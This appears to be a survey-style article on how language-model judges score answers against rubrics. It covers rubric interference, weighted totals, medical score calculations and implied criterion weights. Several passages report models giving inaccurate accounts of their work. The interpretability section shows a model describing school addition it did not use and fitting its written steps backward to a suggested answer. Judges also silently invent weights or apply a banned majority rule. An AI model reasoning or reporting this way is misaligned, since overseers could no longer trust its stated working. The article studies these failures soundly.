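A judge can score each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. If a criterion's score depends only on its own wording, the two methods should agree. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that they often don't. It uses the term *rubric interference* for the way the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt.

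The main test compared verdicts on HealthBench criteria judged alone with verdicts on the same criteria judged together, up to ten at a time. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, 88.7% of the verdicts matched, and 36% of the answers had every verdict match. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to exclude an answer. If each of ten verdicts has a 0.887 chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do is 0.887¹⁰ = 0.30. Noise accounts for little of the change, because reruns gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. At 98%, the chance that all ten verdicts stay the same is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82.

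Interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored on a five-level scale, Qwen3-32B's scores differed from those it gave when judging each criterion alone by an average of 0.20 points when two criteria shared a prompt and 0.36 points when eight did. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, which should have been easy to ignore, all of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same on only 20% of the answers.

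The order of the criteria also matters. Xu and colleagues found that a criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest difference was 0.80.

In one example from the interference study, an assistant filled in a blank with the term "business ethics management" and cited no source. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged each criterion alone. When it judged them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. A halo effect would have moved both scores in the same direction, so interference can't be only a halo effect.

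The proposed remedy is a training method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), which uses the model's separate judgments to correct its joint ones. It works in four steps:

1. The model judges all the criteria together and writes an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program cuts the text into one passage per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt, and calculates how probable each next word would be.
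4. Training moves the model's own word probabilities towards the copy's.

A second term in the training objective, with a weight of 0.4, keeps the verdicts and format close to what the copy would produce when given all the criteria. Without this term, the model soon lost the ability to produce the required format.

On ResearchQA, Qwen3-8B's joint and separate scores matched on 59% of answers, up from 22%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the share stayed at 36%. The gains were also smaller for models that reason at length before answering, where it is harder to tell which passage belongs to which criterion. Qwen3-14B's share on ResearchQA rose from 22% to 29% with such reasoning and from 23% to 52% without it.

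SARA treats the separate verdicts as correct, but they may not be. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged the criteria together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. Seeing related criteria side by side may have helped. After training, agreement fell to 73.1% together and 70.6% separately, even though Qwen3-8B had become more consistent.

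### Changing what a criterion means

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judge whether answers from four models met HealthBench criteria. They then trained a text classifier to predict these verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without showing it the answer or the conversation. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" verdicts and the accuracy on "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%.

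Even a perfect judge that read every answer carefully could produce this result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An experienced teacher can often guess from an exam question how many students will fail it, even when the marking is fair. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet also tended to be longer, perhaps because they asked for more. A better test would be whether the wording predicts the judge's verdicts more accurately than it predicts doctors' verdicts on the same answers.

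Because difficulty could explain the result, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, a model wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs, both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. A judge that ignored the answers would have got both wrong as often as both right, so this one was responding to them, but weakly. Random variation probably contributed, since the study used a temperature of 1.0 and reports no reruns of unchanged pairs.

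The other experiment comes closest to testing whether the criterion's words decide the verdict. A model rewrote the criterion to reverse its meaning, while the answer stayed the same. The verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. Bagaria and colleagues say a judge that is sensitive to the criterion should always flip its verdict, but that holds only if exactly one of the two criteria must be true. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises the patient to see a doctor" nor "advises the patient not to see a doctor", so the judge should mark both as unmet. The judge marked both versions as unmet in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. Some of these verdicts may be correct, so the flip rates could make the judge look less sensitive than it is.

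Other work suggests that the content of a rubric affects scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another, but not more with people. It also cites a study by Huynh and colleagues in which representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics reduced it. But the written criteria can also be redundant, as in Lin's exam study when the judges had the official answer. When Lin withheld both the criteria and the official answer, the differences between the scores of better and worse answers shrank to about two thirds of their usual size.

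Kim and colleagues found that most scores followed the reversed scale, but this doesn't show how much a criterion's definition matters. A judge could form one general impression of a summary, call it excellent, and correctly write 1 for coherence, relevance and consistency without using any of the three definitions. Reversing the criteria themselves could detect this, if every answer must meet at least one of the two versions. For example, every answer either mentions a dose or doesn't, so a judge that marks both "mentions a dose" and "does not mention a dose" as unmet has made a mistake.

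## Does the total come from the calculation shown?

As a formula, the weighted total on a scoring sheet is

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is its stated weight, and n is the number of criteria. When the weights add up to 1, the total is on the same scale as the scores. The history essay's scores of 8, 6 and 9 gave 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6.

Weights can also be negative, for things an answer shouldn't do. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with two desirable properties, weighted 10 and 5, and an undesirable one, weighted −10. An answer that scores 4 and 2 on the desirable properties and 3 on the undesirable one has 40 + 10 − 30 = 20 weighted points. Dividing by 60, the most the desirable properties could have earned, and multiplying by 100 gives 33.3. In that system the judge supplies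 only the criterion scores. Many other judges also write the total, which can then be wrong in three ways.

### What a calculator can catch

The simplest failure is wrong arithmetic. The judge writes 7.9 under three products that add up to 7.6.

Another is backward fitting, in which the judge settles on 7.6 first and then finds criterion scores that produce it. This is easy because once the judge has written 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, the completeness score has to be (7.6 − 4.0 − 1.8) / 0.2 = 9. The judge also has many combinations to choose from, since 13 sets of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 give exactly 7.6 with these weights. They include 10, 2 and 10, for an accurate and complete essay that is nearly unreadable, and 6, 10 and 8, for a very clear essay with many errors.

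The remaining failure occurs when the rubric doesn't determine a result and the judge supplies one without saying how. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this *silent value completion*. For example, if the rubric names the three criteria but gives no weights, the essay could score 7.67 with equal weights or 7.0 with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A judge that reports either number has decided how much clarity matters, which was the rubric author's job. The four-criterion prompt from Tapwal and colleagues also leaves the weighting to the judge.

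Re-adding the scores on a score sheet catches only arithmetic errors. The sum will be correct if the judge chose the total first and then picked scores to match it. If the judge made up the weights, the sheet either shows no formula to recompute or shows those weights and a total that matches them.

A total can exceed the maximum even when the addition is correct. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a GPT-4o judge gave 2.00 points on an exam question worth 1.25, and its scores added up correctly to 10.35 out of 10. Judges in that study sometimes graded two parts of a question together when they should have graded only the second. Checking each score against its maximum would have caught the excess score, which checking the addition alone would miss.

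### How one model adds

Backward fitting is hard to detect without looking inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example by tracing the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They built a simplified copy of the network out of *features*, internal signals that each tend to respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then suppressed or swapped some features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the trace predicted.

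For 36 + 59, the trace showed two pathways working at the same time. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately, by whatever method worked.

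A model can give the right sum and a false account of how it got there. But the model that did this had to answer in one word, so it had no written steps to rely on. A judge that writes out 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 could be using each number to work out the total.

The harder problem is more like filling in a scoring sheet. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do without a calculator. The prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for these numbers made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps led to the new one. A model scoring with a rubric would be working backward in the same way if it chose 9 for completeness because the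 total had to be 7.6.

The model didn't fit its work to the suggested answer when it could solve the problem. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 and got 8, whatever answer the prompt suggested. If judges behave similarly, they are less likely to do any fitting in the weighted sum than in the criterion scores, because a judge can calculate the sum of 4.0, 1.8 and 1.8 but can't calculate whether an essay deserves a 6 or a 7 for clarity.

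That is only an analogy, because the researchers traced a few short prompts, none of which involved grading. The simplified copy captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and some of the interventions had to be unnaturally strong to change the answer. The method couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer. The study shows that a language model can fit its working to a result, but it does not show how often model judges do this.

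### Reciting a formula and using it

Doctors also use scoring sheets with published weights, so researchers can check a model's total against the correct one. The revised Geneva score, for example, estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It gives 1 point for being over 65, 2 for coughing up blood, 3 for pain in one leg, 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more, and further points for other findings. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate, and 11 or more high. A 72-year-old with a heart rate of 104 who is coughing up blood has 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 points, and pain in one leg would raise the total to 11.

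Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 384 possible patients. They first listed the findings, without naming the score, and asked for a weight for each. The model gave the published weights all 20 times. They then described each patient and asked for a one-word risk category, using two wordings and running each twice:

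| | Every finding marked present or absent | Only the present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Category agrees with the revised Geneva score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients called low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Stated total is correct | 104 of 197 | 89 of 97 |

The last row exists because the model often wrote out a calculation despite the instruction to answer in one word. When it showed its reasoning, it named a Geneva score about 91% of the time under both wordings. So with the longer description, a reader would often see a respected formula named beside a total that the formula doesn't give.

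It is less clear where these calculations went wrong, because Heston and Hwang compared each total with the correct one and did not check the individual points. The model may have misread a finding or added the points incorrectly, and 16 of the 93 wrong totals under the longer wording matched a simplified version of the Geneva score. The totals also come from only 294 of 1,536 responses, and the model might have calculated differently in the others.

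The study also found that in 2 to 3% of comparisons, a patient with all of another patient's risk factors plus at least one more received a lower category. A formula in which risk factors only add points could not produce this result, and the study says no set of weights can explain it. However, 23 to 27% of patients changed category when the researchers repeated the same prompts, so random variation could account for many of these contradictions even if the model was using sensible weights.

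Readers can spot some mismatches without knowing the correct answer. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* looked at eleven models that gave both a numerical risk of heart disease and a risk category. The category is supposed to follow from the number and the patient's age, so a reader with the official thresholds could identify every mismatch. The number and category matched in 37.5% of outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.7% of those from GPT-5.

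Accurate components don't guarantee an accurate total either. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, gave six models the records of 255 heart patients and asked for three risk scores, each with its components. On average, the models got 92 to 93% of the components right on each score. Many did at least as well as the treating physicians on the two scores that only require adding points, but most failed to on EuroSCORE II, where a further formula turns the weighted sum into a probability. Since component accuracy was similar, the harder calculation probably explains much of the difference, although EuroSCORE II also has more components to get wrong. If each component independently has a 92% chance of being right, ten components will all be right only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

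Models are most likely to get a component wrong when it requires some interpretation. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, models did well on most items of two clotting-risk scores. They did worst on items that depend on timing or context, such as whether the patient had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours.

### Right totals with wrong steps

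Mistakes can also cancel out. A model that missed the patient's leg pain but wrongly counted an earlier blood clot, also worth 3 points, would still get 11, and anyone who checked only the total would mark it correct.

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of about 1,000 medical calculations, checks only the final answer and accepts anything within 5% of the correct number. This catches some plain mistakes, such as when one model calculated a patient's LDL cholesterol as 215 − 10 − 385/5 and gave 142 instead of 128. But a small error can pass, and so can a wrong formula that gives a similar number.

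In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a language model check four things in each calculation: the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. They counted a calculation as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the old check to 43.6% under the new one. If both figures cover the same cases, about 30% of the answers that passed the old check failed the new one.

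That doesn't mean 30% of the correct totals had wrong steps behind them, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance. If the correct answer is 10.65, the old check accepts anything from about 10.12 to 11.18. The new one requires an answer given to two decimal places to be within 0.005, so some of the newly failed answers may only have had rounding errors. The checking model also makes mistakes. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with human experts on 78% of its verdicts about extracted values and 98% of those about final answers. A calculation has to pass four checks, so one wrongly failed check is enough to fail a correct calculation. The benchmark's own answers weren't fully reliable either. The researchers had to discard 108 of the 1,048 cases, and *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) also found errors when it compared the benchmark's 55 calculators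 with their clinical sources.

A calculation with a wrong step can still be faithful, like the scoring sheet from the judge that had learned the wrong dates. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measures the links between steps separately, as *derivation correctness*. A program checks whether each conclusion follows from the previous step under the medical rule, whether or not that step was right. A model with high derivation correctness and poor accuracy needs better inputs. But like any recomputation, this measure would also give a perfect score to a chain that the model had fitted to its answer.

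Some evidence suggests that the written steps affect the result. GPT-4o got 14% of the equation-based problems right when it had to give only a number and 44% when it wrote out its working, even though it then had to pass all four checks. For scores that add up points, accuracy rose from 24% to 43%. Writing out the working would not have improved accuracy so much if the model had already settled its answers. This doesn't show that every written step was necessary, or that the same would happen on a task without a correct answer.

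### When the rubric doesn't pick a winner

These medical formulas all determine a result, but rubrics for comparing answers often don't, even when every criterion score is beyond dispute. Pan and colleagues give the example of the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost, while Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
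|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

The rubric permits both weightings and everything between them. Across that range, A's total minus B's varies from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither response wins. In general, A wins if the smallest difference is above zero, B wins if the largest is below zero, and otherwise the rubric supports no winner.

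Narrowing the permitted weights can settle whether A or B wins. If the rubric's author required a weight of at least 0.30 for each of the first two criteria, A's total would be at least 0.60 and B's at most 0.40, so A would win by at least 0.20.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. They generated pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, and scored them on five pass-or-fail criteria that a program could verify. In the main test, the judges saw only whether each criterion favored A, B or neither, without the answers themselves. The instructions gave a complete rule, called *strict Pareto*. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must call the pair underdetermined. The prompt explicitly banned inventing weights or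 priorities and going by the majority of criteria.

Six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) took this test without reasoning before they answered. All six were right on every one of the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 with no difference. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked winners anyway in 9 to 81% of cases. To see whether these picks reflected a preference for one of the responses, the researchers swapped A and B and ran the test again:

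| Judge | Conflicts where it picked a winner, original order | Same response picked in both orders | "A" picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |

In all 577 cases where a judge picked the same response in both orders, it picked the one favored by more criteria, which matched the majority rule that the prompt had banned. These cases are about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported picks in the original order. The rest changed when the responses were swapped, and most of GLM-4-9B's changed because it picked whichever response was labeled A.

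Going by the majority of criteria gives them all equal weight, which may not be what the rubric's author wanted. Suppose A is better on four criteria and B on one. If each criterion has a weight of 0.2, A wins by 0.60. But if B's one advantage is correctness, with a weight of 0.6, and the other criteria have weights of 0.1 each, B wins by 0.20. The models' stable choices match what counting criteria would give, but the results don't show that the models counted internally.

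### What reasoning fixes

Letting the models reason first nearly eliminated the problem. The researchers ran three models on all 243 possible combinations of five entries, in both orders, three formats and three repetitions. With reasoning turned on, the models made 2 unsupported picks in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. In one, Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B acknowledged a conflict of four criteria against one but still chose the majority side. The models also got all 3,402 other cases right, so they weren't calling everything underdetermined. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B picked winners in 79% of conflicts in one format. Turning on reasoning may change more about a model than the text it writes, so the experiment doesn't show that the written steps alone caused the improvement.

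Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but most judging prompts don't contain one. When the researchers showed the six original models the full answers and asked only which was better overall, the models picked a winner in 97 to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts, even though they could have declared a tie. Each verdict therefore rested on a weighting that nobody had stated, though the models broke no instruction by choosing one.

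Newer models are more cautious, but they still do this. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, as full text and with reasoning enabled. Under the strict Pareto rule, it made no unsupported picks in 400 presentations. When asked for the five comparisons and an overall assessment but not told how to combine them, it picked a winner 176 times. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of the 400 presentations, it didn't state what decided the choice. Its own comparisons showed the conflict every time. In 52 of the 119 it wrote no explanation, and in 49 of those all five comparisons were correct, so someone checking the sheet line by line would have found no error.

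The model picked a winner more often when one side had more criteria in its favor. It did so in 5% of presentations with one criterion on each side, 66% with two against one and 96% with four against one. Many people would make the same choice at four against one, and the verdict may well be sensible. But a reader can't tell that the verdict depends on treating the criteria as roughly equal, and so can't object to that assumption.

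The 29.8% figure may overstate how often the model leaves trade-offs unexplained in normal use. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and the researchers counted only what appeared in the final answer, not in the reasoning before it. On a smaller set of real chatbot answers, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 36 presentations where its own comparisons conflicted, and it gave a reason for the trade-off in 29 of them. A model may have less to explain on simple synthetic tasks.

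These chatbot answers also allow a rough check for backward fitting. The strict Pareto rule forbids picking a winner when the criteria conflict, so a judge that already had a favorite could pick it only by adjusting its criterion scores to remove the conflict. If GPT-6.1-sol had done this, it should have reported fewer conflicts with the rule than without it. It reported 38 conflicts in 145 presentations with the rule and 37 in 145 without it, which shows no sign of fitting in response to the rule. This test would not detect a judge whose first impression influenced its criterion scores in both conditions.

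GPT-6.1-sol's verdicts under the rule always followed from its own criterion scores, but those scores often differed from people's. All four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted on 23 pairs in the set. GPT-6.1-sol's scores nevertheless gave a clear winner in 16 of 45 presentations of these pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B's did in 35 of 46. Both models applied the rule correctly to these scores, though the raters would have disputed the scores themselves.

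### Declaring the missing weights

Pan and colleagues propose *identified-first evaluation*, which separates three questions that a single verdict combines. A program first uses the interval test to check whether the rubric supports a winner. If it doesn't and the user needs one anyway, someone must add a premise, such as a limit on the weights, and record it. The last step compares the resulting verdicts with the judgments of the people they are meant to represent.

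They tested the added premise on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged which of two chatbot conversations was better on each of four criteria and which was better overall. Strict Pareto gave a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favor A and one favors B, A's smallest possible lead is now 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins. If two favor A, one favors B and one is tied, the smallest lead is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, so the pair stays undecided.

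This premise settled another 756 comparisons (2.5% of the total). Where people had named an overall winner, the new verdicts contradicted them 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict Pareto verdicts. When the researchers allowed the criterion for trust, ethics and safety a weight of up to 0.55, a three-to-one majority no longer won if safety was the one criterion against it, because the smallest possible lead became 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. That left 238 of the 756 undecided. Someone who cares a lot about safety might prefer this higher limit, and could ask for it because the weights were written down.

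The interval test takes the criterion scores as given, and it matters a great deal who gave them. In MultiPref, the collection that supplied the chatbot answers, four people judge each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. The researchers applied strict Pareto to each person's own criterion scores and then to the average of the other three people's scores. Across 2,707 comparisons where both sets of scores produced a winner and the person had an overall preference, the result contradicted that preference 0.6% of the time with the person's own scores and 28.8% of the time with the others' average. Using one other person's scores instead of the average made no clear difference.

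The 0.6% would be just as low whether people based their overall preferences on their criterion scores or chose a favorite first and filled in the criteria to match, so it isn't evidence that the scores came first. Many of the lecturers who thought aloud while grading seem to have chosen first.

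## Do the stated weights match the weights the judgments imply?

When a program adds up the criterion scores, it uses the weights written into it. An overall judgment may not follow the stated weights, so researchers have to infer from the judgments how much each criterion counts.

Suppose correcting only the dates in the history essay raises its accuracy score from 8 to 10. With the stated weight of 0.5, the overall judgment should rise by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If it rises by only 0.4, the implied weight is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

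Pairs of essays that differ on just one criterion are rare, so researchers usually estimate all the weights together. They collect criterion scores and overall judgments for several hundred essays and fit a regression, which finds the values of b that bring this equation closest to the judge's actual answers:

overall judgment = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × completeness + error

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the implied weights, b₀ accounts for a judge that is harsh or lenient overall, and the error is what the three scores don't explain. For a judge that picks between two answers, a logistic regression predicts the probability of each choice from the differences between the answers. Its coefficients are larger when the judge is more predictable, so only their proportions can be compared with the stated weights.

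The criterion scores and the overall judgments should come from separate requests. A judge that gives both in one response can calculate the overall score from the criterion scores using the stated weights. The regression will then return those weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even if the judge weighs the criteria differently when it doesn't do the calculation.

### Correlated and missing criteria

Suppose every essay in the sample gets the same score for accuracy as for clarity. A judge that weights accuracy at 0.5 and clarity at 0.3 adds 0.8 times that score to its judgment, and so does a judge that weights them at 0.2 and 0.6. Their judgments are identical, so no regression can distinguish them. Real criteria rarely match this exactly, but their scores often rise and fall together, with or without a halo effect. The estimated weights then depend on the few essays where the two scores differ,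 and another sample could give quite different estimates.

A criterion missing from the list can cause an error that is harder to notice. A judge might state a weight of 0.2 for completeness but ignore it, and instead add 0.2 points for each step up a ten-step scale of length. If each extra point of completeness came with one extra step of length, the regression would give completeness a weight of 0.2, and the judge would pass the check.

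Both problems affect a well-known early finding. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges compare chatbots' answers with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The judges gave separate preferences for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, plus an overall preference, with no instructions on how to rank the five criteria. Across the chatbots, the style score had an average correlation of .999 with the overall score, followed by completeness (.963), correctness (.881), safety (.727) and conciseness (.114). Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues concluded that judges implicitly favor style and completeness.

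These figures compare scores for whole models, one criterion at a time, so they aren't implied weights. Models that write polished answers may also write more accurate ones, and a judge that based the style score on its general impression would produce the same .999.

The same study also altered the answers themselves, which is better evidence. Rewriting all of the top model's answers in an obnoxiously sarcastic tone lowered its benchmark score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact in each answer false lowered it by only 13%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a change of tone affects the whole answer and a false fact may take up one line. Still, few people would write a rubric that penalizes rudeness so much more than factual error. The judges were all models from 2024 or earlier.

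Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) then fitted the regression to individual comparisons. The five criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they explained 29% when the model reasoned first and 10 to 13% when it didn't. These figures allow for curved relationships and interactions between criteria, which added less than 4 percentage points to the variation explained by a plain weighted sum.

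Some of the unexplained part, which the study treats as a departure from the rubric, may be legitimate. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge that gave correctness more weight for code than for poetry would be following instructions, but a regression with one set of weights would make it look erratic. This alone is unlikely to account for the almost 90% left unexplained for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

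The criteria explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's judgments, but 99.8% once the researchers converted those judgments into leaderboard ratings. A near-perfect correlation between models, like the .999 for style, can therefore hide a lot of unexplained variation in the individual verdicts.

### Candidates made to order

Researchers can avoid correlated criteria by writing the material themselves. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) created profiles of fictional software developers on a freelance marketplace. They used every combination of levels of skill, experience, daily rate, reputation, working preferences, work history and education, and varied the first names to suggest gender and ethnicity. In the resulting 10,800 profiles, experienced developers are no more expensive and no better reviewed than beginners.

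Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and inexpensive model, scored each profile against 16 job descriptions, which made 172,800 pairs. It expressed the probability of hiring as a score out of 10. Since the attributes vary independently, each regression coefficient is the average effect of changing that one item. These are some of the changes relative to a strong candidate who fits the job:

| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
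|---|---|
| One year of experience where the job requires five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female instead of male European name | +0.002 (not significant) |

Adding up such effects explained 90% of the variation in scores. A more flexible method that allows for interactions between attributes explained 93%. The judge scored much as if it were using a weighted sheet, although nobody had given it one. Its scores were far more orderly than the verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto, but it could read the attributes directly from the profile, while the judges on Arena-Hard-Auto had to assess correctness and style themselves.

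The size of a coefficient depends on the levels the researchers chose. Experience has the largest coefficient partly because the weak candidates had only one year of it, and a candidate with four years would presumably have been penalized less. A claim that a judge "cares most about experience" should therefore state the range of experience tested.

The model also penalized freelancers for charging low rates. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", even though the profile stated the freelancer's years of experience. A client who listed price as a criterion would probably have expected a lower price to raise the score.

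An average weight can also hide different weights for different groups. Changing a European man's name to an Arabic one had almost no effect on average. But for men with Arabic names, the penalty for missing experience was 0.071 points smaller and the penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger. These differences are tiny on a ten-point scale. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank profiles side by side, demographic details counted for more, so weights implied by one task may not hold for another.

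### Same qualities, different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study of implied weights. It had 21 judges pick the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. In separate requests, the judges picked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor, factual accuracy and verbosity. They compared the responses on each attribute twice, once in each order, which took 182.7 million requests.

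Cao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why judges might disagree about a winner. Judges may see different qualities in the responses (*perception*) or give the same qualities different importance (*prioritization*). In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

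When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Seven people who rated 23 selected pairs also agreed more often on attributes (92.3%) than on winners (62.1%).

However, the 85.9% excludes the two smallest judges, which mostly picked whichever response came second. Including them lowers it to 83.6%. It also counts an attribute only when each judge named the same response in both orders, which happened in 22% of the possible comparisons. Agreement falls to 69.5% if only the first answers are used. Over all pairs, regardless of the winners, judges' first answers agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%). It makes sense to drop answers that flip with the order, but the judges picked winners in only one order, so those verdicts were not filtered this way. Part of the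 contrast may come from measuring attributes more carefully.

Judges also agreed least on some of the attributes that best predicted their choices. When judges picked different winners, agreement across all 21 judges was 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. So in many disputes, the judges may simply disagree about which response is right.

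Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by fitting a logistic regression to its choices, with one weight per attribute. Each judge's weights were reproducible, with reliability between .911 and .986 when the researchers fitted each half of the data separately. Different judges' weights correlated only .609 on average. In simulations where every judge had the same true weights, the correlation was .944, so estimation error explains little of the difference between judges.

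The weights also differed when every judge was given the same majority view of the attributes, with a correlation of .575. In that case, Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above a correct final answer, and the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above a correct final answer.

Single weights like these are hard to interpret, because the 87 attributes include near-synonyms such as depth, detail level and elaboration. It is also uncertain how much the differences matter in practice, since quite different weights can evidently lead to the same winner most of the time. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of a judge's choices, and when the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, the figure dropped only to about 80%.

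The regression also assumes that a judge adds up its attribute comparisons, but nothing in the data shows that it does. Cao and colleagues write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". A judge could form a single impression, without weighing attributes separately, and still have stable implied weights.

### Does naming the criteria change the weights?

The study also compared two ways of bringing a judge's decisions closer to a set of reference labels, mostly people's preferences and benchmark answers. A regression on these labels gave target weights for the 87 attributes. One method kept a judge's attribute comparisons and had a program combine them using the target weights. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

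The other method was to write a rubric. For each source of data, four judges received the six attributes with the largest target weights as criteria and then picked winners as before. In this table, alignment is the similarity between the judge's implied weights and the target, with 100 meaning the same proportions:

| Judge | Agreement with labels, before → after | Alignment with target weights, before → after |
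|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% → 66.8% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% → 68.1% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% → 73.3% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% → 68.1% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

The rubric made all four judges more accurate. It moved the weights of three toward the target, but Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved away. Anyone who checked only Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy would have concluded that it had adopted the rubric's priorities.

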